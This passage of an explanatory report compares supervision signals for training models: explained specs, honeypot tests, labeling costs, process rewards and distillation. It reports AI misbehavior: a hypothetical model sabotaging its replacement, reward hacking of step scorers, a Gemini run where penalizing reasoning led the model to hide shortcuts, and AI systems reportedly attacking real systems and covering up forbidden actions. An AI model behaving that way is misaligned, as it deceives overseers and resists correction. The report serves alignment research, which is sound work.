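The advantage of training on documents first can also disappear with enough data. On Qwen3, training on conversations with a chain of thought alone eventually reached the same near-zero misbehavior, at which point the test was too easy to reveal any remaining difference. For this model, a developer with many good examples that state reasons may gain little from also explaining the spec in documents.

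### Rules, reasons and more rules

Longer explanations might help because they give reasons or because they say more about what to do. To compare the two, Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and a third added enough subrules to make it as long as the version with reasons. The researchers trained Qwen models on equal amounts of text about each spec.

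Reasons and subrules both reduced misbehavior compared with the five rules alone. Reasons did more than subrules to prevent one kind of error, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. The table gives the rate of this error as a percentage.

| Spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20 | 6 |
| Five rules with subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Five rules with reasons | 2 | 0 |

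For example, a model about to be replaced could sabotage its replacement by deciding that it violates a rule against "unauthorized changes". A subrule can forbid this sabotage, but the model may find another way to misuse the rule. If the spec explains that the rule exists to keep humans in control, that explanation counts against all such misuses. Similarly, Just and colleagues found that a model learned faster from general rationales for preferences, which recur across many examples, than from detailed ones.

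Subrules also helped, so a developer who can list most of the situations that matter may get much of the intended behavior from more detailed rules. Reasons should have their largest advantage over subrules in cases the list misses, but the experiment doesn't separate those cases from the ones the subrules covered.

### An outside test of document training

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated parts of this work outside Anthropic. The main honeypot result held up, although the gain for Qwen3 was small. When they retested the published models, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 3% of the time with documents and 48% without, while Qwen3 misbehaved 11% of the time with documents and 14% without. When they rebuilt the training process for Qwen2.5, the rates were 6% and 44%.

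The cheese result was less reliable. Documents that praise American things may make a model more pro-American even without any cheese conversations. The original claim is stronger, because it says that the documents change what the model learns from the conversations. To test this, Baines and colleagues calculated

(documents and cheese − cheese only) − (documents only − neither),

where each term is a model's score for the intended value. If the four scores are 0.80, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.50, the result is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. The documents then add 0.15 more when the model also learns from the conversations.

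They measured this for both values in six models, with one training run each. Six of the twelve effects were clearly positive, one was borderline, and the other five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed a clear effect for American values (0.16) but none for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo model showed an effect for affordability (0.20) but almost none for American values. The documents can change how a model interprets ambiguous examples, but they don't do so reliably.

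Their larger experiments used an invented job: an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter ranks the crews by criteria such as who has had the fewest voyages this year, while a profit rule always picks the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about one rule or the other. They then trained it on 8,192 assignments for which both rules gave the same answer. On later assignments where the rules disagreed, the model taught the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model taught the profit rule followed it 92% of the time.

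Replacing 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones that favored profit over the charter reduced how often the model followed the charter from 90% to 13%. The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

Every assignment that could distinguish between the two rules favored profit, and the other 98% fitted both. If an ideal learner allows each rule a 5% error rate, one distinguishing assignment multiplies the odds in favor of profit by 19, and ten multiply them by about 6 trillion. After 164, almost any learner should adopt the profit rule. Baines and colleagues present this result as evidence that document training is fragile, but it shows that documents determine which rule is learned only when the examples fit both.

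A similar test on Qwen2.5 is more worrying because most of its examples demonstrated the intended behavior. Replacing 2% of them with bad examples raised misbehavior from 6% to 31% in the model trained on documents, and from 44% to 65% in the model trained without them. With 20% bad examples, the model trained on documents misbehaved 67% of the time, as often as before any of this training. Baines and colleagues point out that the original paper's evidence of resistance to bad examples came from a chart on which misbehavior started near 50%, although the paper elsewhere reports 5% for the same training. That high starting rate left little room for an increase.

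The researchers also tested whether documents can teach rules that the examples never show. The examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced worked cases of these two clauses in the documents with general descriptions of the same length. In another test, which used an invented programming language, training on examples of four rules made models follow four undemonstrated rules less often than before.

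These results are weaker evidence about reasons than about rules. In the instructions for writing the documents, the clerk's aim was to apply the charter exactly, with no explanation of why the charter ranks crews as it does. A model can't work out an arbitrary ranking from a general value. The experiment therefore resembles training on rules alone, which was also the weakest of the three specs compared.

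### Missing comparisons with preferences and rewards

Both Anthropic studies mainly compare against imitation of good responses, not outcome-level preferences, so they don't show how many preferences a stated reason can replace. Kutasov and colleagues came closest when they selected test-like transcripts using scores from a reward model trained on preferences. This worked even worse than selecting transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation. They suspect that the reward model was poor at recognizing good conduct in these situations. A fairer test would collect preferences between responses to the same dilemmas, add reasons to half of them, and compare how many of each kind a model needs.

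Outcome rewards may also change how much the documents matter. In the crew-assignment task, Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma model on the ambiguous assignments using either imitation or GRPO. With imitation, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points compared with unrelated documents. With GRPO and no chain of thought, the same documents raised it by only 8 points, and the model mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

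Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behavior, which was consistent with the documents. Baines and colleagues cite experiments by Korbak and others at OpenAI in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear during later training in reasoning.

Rewards without stated reasons can generalize well. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) followed up an OpenAI study that rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. After training with GRPO, the open model GPT-OSS-20B improved on new subjects and on general alignment tests, and asking it to play a bad character was less likely to make it misbehave. The gains were much weaker on other models, perhaps because those models had less room to improve or needed better training data. The result suggests that developers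 may be able to do better than imitation even without explanations.

### Behavior outside fictional dilemmas

The honeypots are invented stories, which affects what they measure. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a drama and acts as it predicts a fictional AI would. Training on stories about well-behaved AI could change that prediction without changing what the model does in ordinary work. The audits cover more situations, but they are also artificial.

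Seven months after that study, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, outside such tests, Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, which made investigating the causes increasingly necessary. The post doesn't compare training with and without reasons, so it doesn't contradict the finding that reasons helped in the honeypots. But Anthropic had already adopted these methods for its released models, so near-zero misbehavior in fictional dilemmas is weak evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere. Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The ethical reasoning that such a model does write may be a poorer guide to how it chose its action.

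## What fine-grained labels cost to collect

A saving factor counts examples, but a developer pays for wages and computing. Suppose one outcome-labeled example costs c₁, one finely labeled example costs c₂, and finer labels cut the number of examples needed by a factor of S. The finer labels are cheaper when

S > c₂/c₁.

Each cost should include everything the example requires, such as writing the question and generating the answer. These shared costs push the ratio toward 1, which favors finer labels.

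### When the verdict is expensive and when it is free

Marking spans in a long answer adds little time if the annotator must read it anyway. In the span-label experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues, the full procedure took only 9% longer than collecting a preference alone. A developer who would otherwise collect 1,000 preferences therefore spends no extra annotation time if about 920 marked pairs work as well.

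Step labels are harder to justify on cost when a program can check the answer. Experts in *ROSCOE* (2022) needed slightly over two and a half minutes per example to mark several kinds of error in every step and rate the example overall. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, that costs about $1.25 per example. If generating and checking a solution costs one cent, step labels must reduce the number of solutions needed by a factor of about 126 to break even. Guo measured a factor of 4.8. At the $250 an hour that *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) paid its experts, the break-even factor exceeds 1,000.

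This comparison assumes that the cheap label measures what the developer wants. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts inspect solutions that reached the right answer. The experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of these solutions for school problems, but in 51.8% for the hardest set of competition problems. A developer who wants sound reasoning on such problems can't get it just by buying more answer checks.

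### Seconds per image

Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues (2015) give the most complete list of labeling times in *What's the Point*. They trained networks to assign every pixel of a photograph to one of 20 kinds of object or to the background. Naming the kinds present takes about 20 seconds per image, one second for each of the 20 kinds. Clicking on one object of each kind present adds about 2 seconds, while outlining a single object takes 79 seconds. The scores below measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 100.

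| Label | Seconds per image | Score with all 10,582 images | Images labeled in 60 hours | Score after 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 20.0 | 29.8 | 10,582 | 29.8 |
| One point per class | 22.1 | 42.7 | 9,576 | 42.9 |
| One squiggle per class | 34.9 | 49.1 | 6,064 | 40.2 |
| Full masks | 239.7 | 58.3 | 883 | 22.1 |

Point labels are easily worth the extra time they take to collect. A small part of their advantage over class labels comes from a generic object detector, which would have raised the class-label score to 32.2. Masks take 12 times as long to collect as class labels, and training on 883 images with masks gave a lower score than training on 10,582 with class labels, so masks reduce the number of images needed to match the class-label score by a factor of less than 12. But a developer with about 700 hours for labeling could mask every image and reach a higher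 score than any of the quicker labels did.

The time a label takes also depends on how people make it. Drawing and verifying a bounding box traditionally takes 34.5 seconds. In *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation*, Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2017) instead asked people to click on the object's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points, which took 7 seconds and produced equally accurate detectors. With an average of 2.8 objects per image, boxes would take about 38 seconds per image instead of 115, including the time to rule out absent classes. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) used the method at scale and averaged 7.4 seconds per box.

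Masks have also become faster to collect. In *Segment Anything* (2023), help from a steadily improving model cut the time per mask from 34 to 14 seconds, only twice the time needed for a box. *From colouring-in to pointillism* (2022) replaced outlines with yes-or-no questions about single points, which people answered in 0.8 seconds each. Labeling 50 points per image took 60 seconds, compared with 216 for outlines, and gave 96% of the performance that outlines did.

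Detailed labels suit these tasks because the region is the output the developer wants. For a classifier, a box only supports the class label, and the relative increase in labeling time depends on how long that label takes. If a yes-or-no label takes one second, adding a 7-second box makes the example take eight times as long to label. If a radiologist needs a minute to reach a diagnosis, the same box adds about 12% to the time.

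### Step labels from people

Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels to obtain 800,000 usable ones. They discarded labels that served only as quality checks and those from tasks that labelers couldn't complete. Labelers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and the researchers later used hidden checks to find those whose work had slipped. At first, labelers judged several alternatives at every step, but they spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. The researchers then switched to showing them complete solutions and ended each task at the first error.

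Labeling harder mathematics requires annotators who are harder to find. Zheng and colleagues recruited experts with doctoral-level training, but even they hesitated when they didn't know how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts judged each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. Their agreement figures imply that each usable label took between five and six expert judgments. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test set of step labels on very difficult mathematics, annotation and three rounds of review took more than 500 hours.

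### Disagreement and error

Among the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept, the first three experts agreed on 80% to 96% of the correct ones but only 48% to 67% of the flawed ones, where they had to choose the same step to agree. Exact agreement tends to fall as labels become more detailed, even if each small judgment is reliable. If two people agree on each sentence 97% of the time, independently of the other sentences, they agree on every sentence of a twelve-sentence answer only 69% of the time.

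Statistics that correct for chance can also mislead. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Uesato and colleagues report 92% agreement on the first wrong step, with a kappa of 0.915, after removing unreliable annotators. When annotators judged whole solutions in the final evaluation, agreement was 87% but kappa was only 0.34. These figures imply chance agreement of about 6% for the first wrong step and 80% for whole solutions, where most verdicts were the same. The large difference in kappa is therefore little evidence of which kind of label is more reliable.

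Some disagreement among annotators comes from their instructions. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, better guidelines raised the share of unanimous correctness judgments from 61% to 75%. But agreement doesn't guarantee useful labels. In the study by Bearman and colleagues, people clicked on objects in such predictable places that a model trained on random points on the same objects scored 46.1, compared with 42.7 for one trained on the clicks.

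Workers also make more errors when labels are more detailed. Bearman and colleagues found that workers wrongly marked a class as absent 1% of the time, while 7.2% of their clicks landed on the wrong class. That rate rose to 14.8% when workers had to click on every object, and the extra points didn't improve the model. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that most label errors in the same photograph collection are missing boxes and that wrong class names are rare. A missing box can teach a detector that a real object is background.

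Labeling errors reduce the saving. In a simple model, if a random fraction η of yes-or-no labels is wrong, the average difference between good and bad examples shrinks to 1 − 2η times its original size. Because sampling noise falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels to detect the difference. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate and 2.8 times as many at 20%. If the outcome labels had no errors, a saving factor of 3 would drop to 1.9 at the lower error rate and 1.1 at the higher one. Systematic errors are worse because more data doesn't average them out.

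### The price of rollouts

Rollout estimates need no annotators, but they take a lot of computing. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO*, calculate that 10,000 problems with ten solutions of eight steps each require 800,000 rollouts at one per step. The common choice of eight per step would require 6.4 million. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, estimate that labeling the data for one published process reward model took more than 17 billion generated tokens.

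Chen and colleagues save computing and time by checking fewer steps. They treat the step where their scorer's score drops most as the likely first error, and the model runs rollouts only from that step and the one before it. This cut both computing and time by a factor of two to three. The resulting labels did not always lead to a better model than outcome rewards did. On school mathematics, the method beat GRPO with two small models, but with a third it scored 41.6% to GRPO's 46.2%.

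*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* scores a step by how much it raises the logarithm of the model's probability for the right answer, minus the average rise for several wrong answers. If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of each wrong one, the score is ln 2 + ln 2, or about 1.4. This method generated 98% fewer tokens than rollouts and cut labeling time by 84%. The resulting scorer ranked correct steps above incorrect ones about as well as the rollout-based scorer, and scored 58.8 against 38.8 on a broader test of step checking.

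Rollout labels are also noisy, because a model can fail from a correct step or recover from a wrong one. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that a weak model therefore places the first error too early, while a strong one may place it too late. Its method runs step-by-step rollouts only on wrong solutions to problems the model usually solves, and softens the labels just before the apparent error. With a small model as the labeler, this used 6% of the usual compute.

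### Giving fine labels to only some examples

A developer can mix kinds of labels in one dataset. Bearman and colleagues combined full masks for 100 images with points for the other 10,482. The score rose from 42.7 with points alone to 53.1, two-thirds of the way to the score with masks on every image, while the average labeling time rose only from 22.4 to 24.5 seconds per image. The few masks probably taught the model how far objects extend, which points can't show. Similarly, highlighting half the film reviews in the 2007 experiment gave nearly all the benefit of highlighting them all.

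Selecting which examples to label can further reduce the number of labels needed. Duan and colleagues trained a process reward model with several output branches and requested labels only for solutions on which the branches' predictions conflicted or had low confidence. On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this matched the performance of training on the full set while using half the labels. They also report beating two earlier models with 20% and 6% of those models' labeling budgets, but the earlier models used different data and labeling methods, so only the first comparison isolates the effect of selection.

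Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied selection for models that check reasoning about images. Their dataset contained 565,096 solutions with 3.17 million steps, each labeled from 16 rollouts. They ranked solutions by

[p(1 − p) + 0.05] × R,

where p is the share of steps labeled correct and R is the average rollout success rate of those steps. A solution with six correct steps out of ten and an R of 0.8 scores 0.23, while one with only correct steps and an R of 1 scores 0.05. The first factor favors solutions that mix good and bad steps, and the second avoids steps that count as correct only because one or two rollouts happened to succeed.

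| Training data | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Random 5% | 63.3 | 53.5 |
| Random 10% | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Selected 10% | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| Random 25% | 63.4 | 64.4 |
| Selected 25% | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| All | 65.1 | 65.6 |

The scores are F1 against human step labels. A selected tenth of the data matched the full dataset for one model, and a selected quarter matched it for the other. Selection reduces training but not labeling, because the ranking uses rollout results for every step. The random subsets are a better guide to how much labeling is needed. Labeling a random 5% would have given 86% of the improvement for InternVL but only 24% for Qwen.

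Much of the redundancy arises because only 7.7% of the solutions contained both correct and incorrect steps, and step labels add nothing to the verdict on a fully correct solution. A developer could therefore save on labeling by first using a cheap outcome check or an existing scorer to find solutions likely to contain an error, as Lightman and colleagues did.

### What machine-written labels lose

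A language model can also judge steps directly. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from three sources. The table gives each resulting model's score for finding the first error and its percentage of correct answers when choosing among eight solutions.

| Source of labels | Solutions | Finding the first error | Choosing an answer |
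|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

Human labels were much better for finding errors, even though they covered less than a third as many solutions. They gave no advantage for choosing answers, where majority voting beat all three sources at 66.2%. Whether human labels are worth their price therefore depends on the use. The human labels also covered different solutions, so only the comparison between the model judge and rollouts is controlled. Zhang and colleagues found that training on only the 40% of solutions where the model judge and rollouts agreed about the error's location worked about as well as training on all the model judge's labels. This again reduced the amount of training but not the amount of labeling, since every solution needed both labels first.

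People and models can also divide the work. *SAM 3* (2025) describes a system for outlining every object that matches a phrase, such as the name of a food. When models proposed and checked the outlines, human time fell from 90 to 23 seconds per image-phrase pair. Most of the gain came from phrases that matched nothing in the image, where the time fell from 71 seconds to 6. When there were objects to outline, people still needed 152 seconds, down from 236.

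The researchers also tried labeling food and drink images without any human involvement. Labels that models had both written and checked eventually trained a model about as well as labels that people had checked and corrected, as long as training also included high-quality data from other subjects. Without that data, the machine-made labels produced clearly worse results, mainly because they missed objects that a person would have added.

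Judgments about what people want are harder to delegate to a model, because the answer doesn't contain the annotator's reasons. The model can only infer them from the annotator's verdict, as in the experiment by Just and colleagues.

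## What developers report from large training runs

Companies that train large models often publish technical reports on their methods. A typical report describes one training process for one model and gives a sentence or two of reasons for each choice. It seldom compares two runs that differ only in the kind of supervision, so readers can learn which signals a developer found good enough to rely on, but rarely how much a finer signal reduces the data needed. These reports are useful because they cover training at large scale, and a reward that works for fifty updates can fail after thousands. The most detailed reports come from developers of open models, and the makers of the strongest closed models may work differently.

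### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the best-known account of an abandoned method. The company trained a 671-billion-parameter model, R1-Zero, with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers and the required format. Training took 10,400 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

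DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project but had difficulty defining a step in general reasoning. R1-Zero's answers could run to 65,536 tokens, and the model often stopped to question an earlier line and start again, so it is unclear whether an abandoned attempt should count as an error. DeepSeek also found that labels from models may be unsatisfactory and that human labeling doesn't scale. Experts in *ROSCOE* needed two and a half minutes per example, and at that rate marking all 5.3 million attempts would take about 220,000 hours.

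A developer therefore has to train a scorer on a sample of labels. DeepSeek writes that using one "inevitably leads to reward hacking," in which the model learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Retraining the scorer to correct them takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

The account gives no scores for the abandoned runs. DeepSeek also says that process reward models are good at choosing among finished answers and guiding a search, and that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work. The word "inevitably" is also stronger than the controlled evidence supports. In the VeriGate experiments, training on step scores alone ruined a 1.5-billion-parameter model but lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score by less than a point.

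DeepSeek also avoided reward models that score whole answers on reasoning tasks, for the same reason. For general requests, where no program can check the answer, it trained one reward model on 66,000 preference pairs and another on 106,000 answers labeled safe or unsafe. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

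Outcome rewards also needed a capable starting model. DeepSeek's first attempts, with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, did not meaningfully improve AIME results. DeepSeek attributes this to repetitive text and poor use of long reasoning, but rare success would have the same effect, since a group of attempts that all fail gives GRPO no training signal. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, 16 attempts include at least one success 93% of the time. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, that falls to 15%. A later run with a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics succeeded, which suggests that ability mattered more than size.

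### The signals in use in 2026

Developers still usually train reasoning with outcome checks. *PaperGym* (2026) calls reinforcement learning from automatically checked answers the dominant method. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a smaller model, says its developers chose this method because a program could check every training prompt. They therefore did not need a reward model, whose noise might drown out the signal. In the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), almost all rewards depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. The developers use a reward model's score only in the last of four stages, which concerns general behavior.

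Three reports on large open models, the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), *GLM-5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describe a more varied mix.

| Report | Checkable tasks | Open-ended requests | Token-level distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Rule-based checks | Reward models for helpfulness and safety | Not used |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Programs and a model judge | Model judge with rubrics | Final stage, combined with outcome rewards |
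| *GLM-5* | Right-or-wrong rewards | Rules, outcome reward models and model judges | Final stage |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rule-based checks and test cases | Model judge with rubrics | Final stage, in place of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks |

GLM-5's developers say they combine three signals for open-ended requests because each has different strengths and weaknesses. Rules are precise but cover only what can be written as a rule. Outcome reward models give steady scores but are easier to exploit. Model judges, which write an evaluation before giving a score or instead of one, are harder to exploit but less consistent.

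A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular request. For the question about tides, it might require an answer to mention the Moon, mention the Sun, make no false claims and stay under 300 words. Judging each criterion separately is a form of fine-grained supervision, but *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) points out that developers usually add up the judgments into one score for the finished answer, so most of the detail is lost before training. An answer that only omits the Moon and one that only makes a false claim would both get 0.75, and every token would share that score. *PaperGym* is designed to keep more of the detail by first giving the rubric to a teacher that grades each token, then using it for rewards.

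DeepSeek states that its rubric-guided judge, which is the same model it is training, needs only a minimal set of human annotations to outperform conventional reward models. This implies that the judge saves data, but without the number of annotations or the results of a matched run, nobody can calculate how much.

Explicit step rewards are less common. *ZenGen* (2026) describes one example, a model trained to reason about what other people know and believe. If a question has a known answer, the reward depends on that answer; otherwise, a language model judges the intermediate reasoning. GLM-5's developers use another kind of fine-grained label when they train on recorded attempts at coding and other agent tasks. They keep the mistaken segments in the text but exclude them from the loss, so that the model can learn to recover from errors without learning to make them. They don't report how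 much this helps.

### Distillation from specialists

Token-level distillation, in which a teacher model grades every token of the student's own text, is the finest-grained supervision in these reports. DeepSeek trains more than ten specialist models with GRPO, in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distills them into one model. *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same procedure with six specialists and with answer checks turned off during distillation, and *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses four specialists. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists other models trained similarly.

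Developers say they use distillation mainly because training on one skill tends to damage others, and distillation lets them combine skills with less damage. Saving data is a secondary reason. GLM-5's developers generate one attempt per prompt instead of 32, because they no longer need a group average for comparison. But they also raise the batch size from 32 to 1,024, so generating fewer attempts per prompt doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of attempts.

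MiMo-V2-Flash's developers publish scores before and after this stage. On AIME 2025, the student's score rose from 89.3 to 94.1, slightly above its best teacher's 93.9. On a test of fixing software bugs, it rose from 67.8 to 73.4, just below the teacher's 74.2. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, and it scored 45.4 on a web research test, compared with the teacher's 51.7. Because the developers combine token grades with outcome rewards by default, these scores don't isolate the effect of the token grades.

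DeepSeek's 2025 report contains a closer comparison, although the student was trained to imitate a teacher's text, not graded on its own. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 examples generated with R1 scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 updates with outcome rewards. As in the Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the comparison excludes the resources used to train the teacher.

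A teacher's grades also don't depend on whether the answer is right. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by using the answer check, a coarse but reliable signal, to limit the grade each token can get. Tokens in a correct answer can't receive a negative reward, even if the teacher would have been unlikely to write them, and tokens in a wrong answer can't receive a positive one. This consistently beat ordinary distillation on six reasoning benchmarks.

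### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

With finer supervision, it also matters more which text the signal applies to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so it is evidence about how such a penalty works, not about training at scale.

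Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the terms stayed about as frequent, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in their use.

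The 61% figure overstates even the change in openness. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion as the signs of them, the model would take 126 at the end and mention 80, only 10% fewer than it mentioned at the start.

Penalizing a passage makes it less likely, but changes the behavior it describes only if the two depend on each other closely enough. For example, a model penalized for writing "I am guessing" could learn to guess less or to use the phrase less, and either would reduce the penalty equally. Labeling the behavior itself, such as the line of code that takes the shortcut, avoids this ambiguity. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

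R1 tended to mix languages in its chain of thought, so DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The reasoning became more readable, but task performance fell slightly.

Attention penalties and step scorers had similar effects in some of the controlled experiments. Training on text can change a model's behavior, as it did in Anthropic's experiments, perhaps because the examples paired ethical reasoning with good actions.

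### Why outcome training prevails

Developers might prefer outcome rewards because finer labels add nothing in large training runs, because checking outcomes automatically is so cheap, or because step scorers fail when models are heavily optimized against them.

Token-level distillation is widely used, DeepSeek found that process reward models choose well among answers, and step scores improved on outcome rewards alone in controlled runs. All three are evidence that fine-grained signals add something. But distillation needs a teacher, so its use provides little evidence about whether fine-grained labels would help a model discover a skill that no teacher can demonstrate, as outcome rewards did for R1-Zero.

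Where checks are unavailable, developers use rubrics, model judges and, in ZenGen's case, rewards for intermediate reasoning, as we would expect if easy checks are the reason. Mellum2's developers explicitly give the availability of checks as their reason. Easy checks explain why few developers pay people to mark steps in mathematics, but not why they don't add step scores from models, which need no annotators. The computation required may be part of the answer, since estimating step labels from rollouts can take billions of tokens.

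The failure of scorers explains this better and has the most direct support, from DeepSeek's account and from the controlled runs in which models exploited step scorers. But learned scorers of whole answers can fail too, as DeepSeek's limit of 400 updates shows. These failures are therefore a reason to use checks that a model can't fool, not a reason to avoid fine-grained supervision.

Developers can optimize so heavily against distillation's token grades partly because the student's average reward can never exceed zero. Each grade is the log of the teacher's probability for a token minus the log of the student's, and the average reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the teacher gives two possible words probabilities of 70% and 30%. A student that chooses the more likely word 99% of the time averages −0.31, so exaggerating the teacher's preference lowers its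 reward. A step scorer has no such limit, and a model can keep raising its score with text that the scorer overrates. Because the distillation reward is highest when the student matches the teacher, pure distillation also can't take a student beyond its teacher.

The evidence better fits the explanation that answer checks are cheap and learned step scorers are exploitable than the view that detailed feedback is worthless. To test these explanations, a developer could train the same model on the same problems in three ways: with answer checks alone, with a learned step scorer added, and with step verdicts added from a source the model can't learn to exploit, such as a program that verifies each line of a formal proof. If the reliable step verdicts didn't improve results, detailed feedback would have little value at that scale. If they helped and the learned scorer didn't, the problem would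 be the scorer. If both helped, but less than spending the same money on more attempts with answer checks, cost would explain the preference for answer checks.
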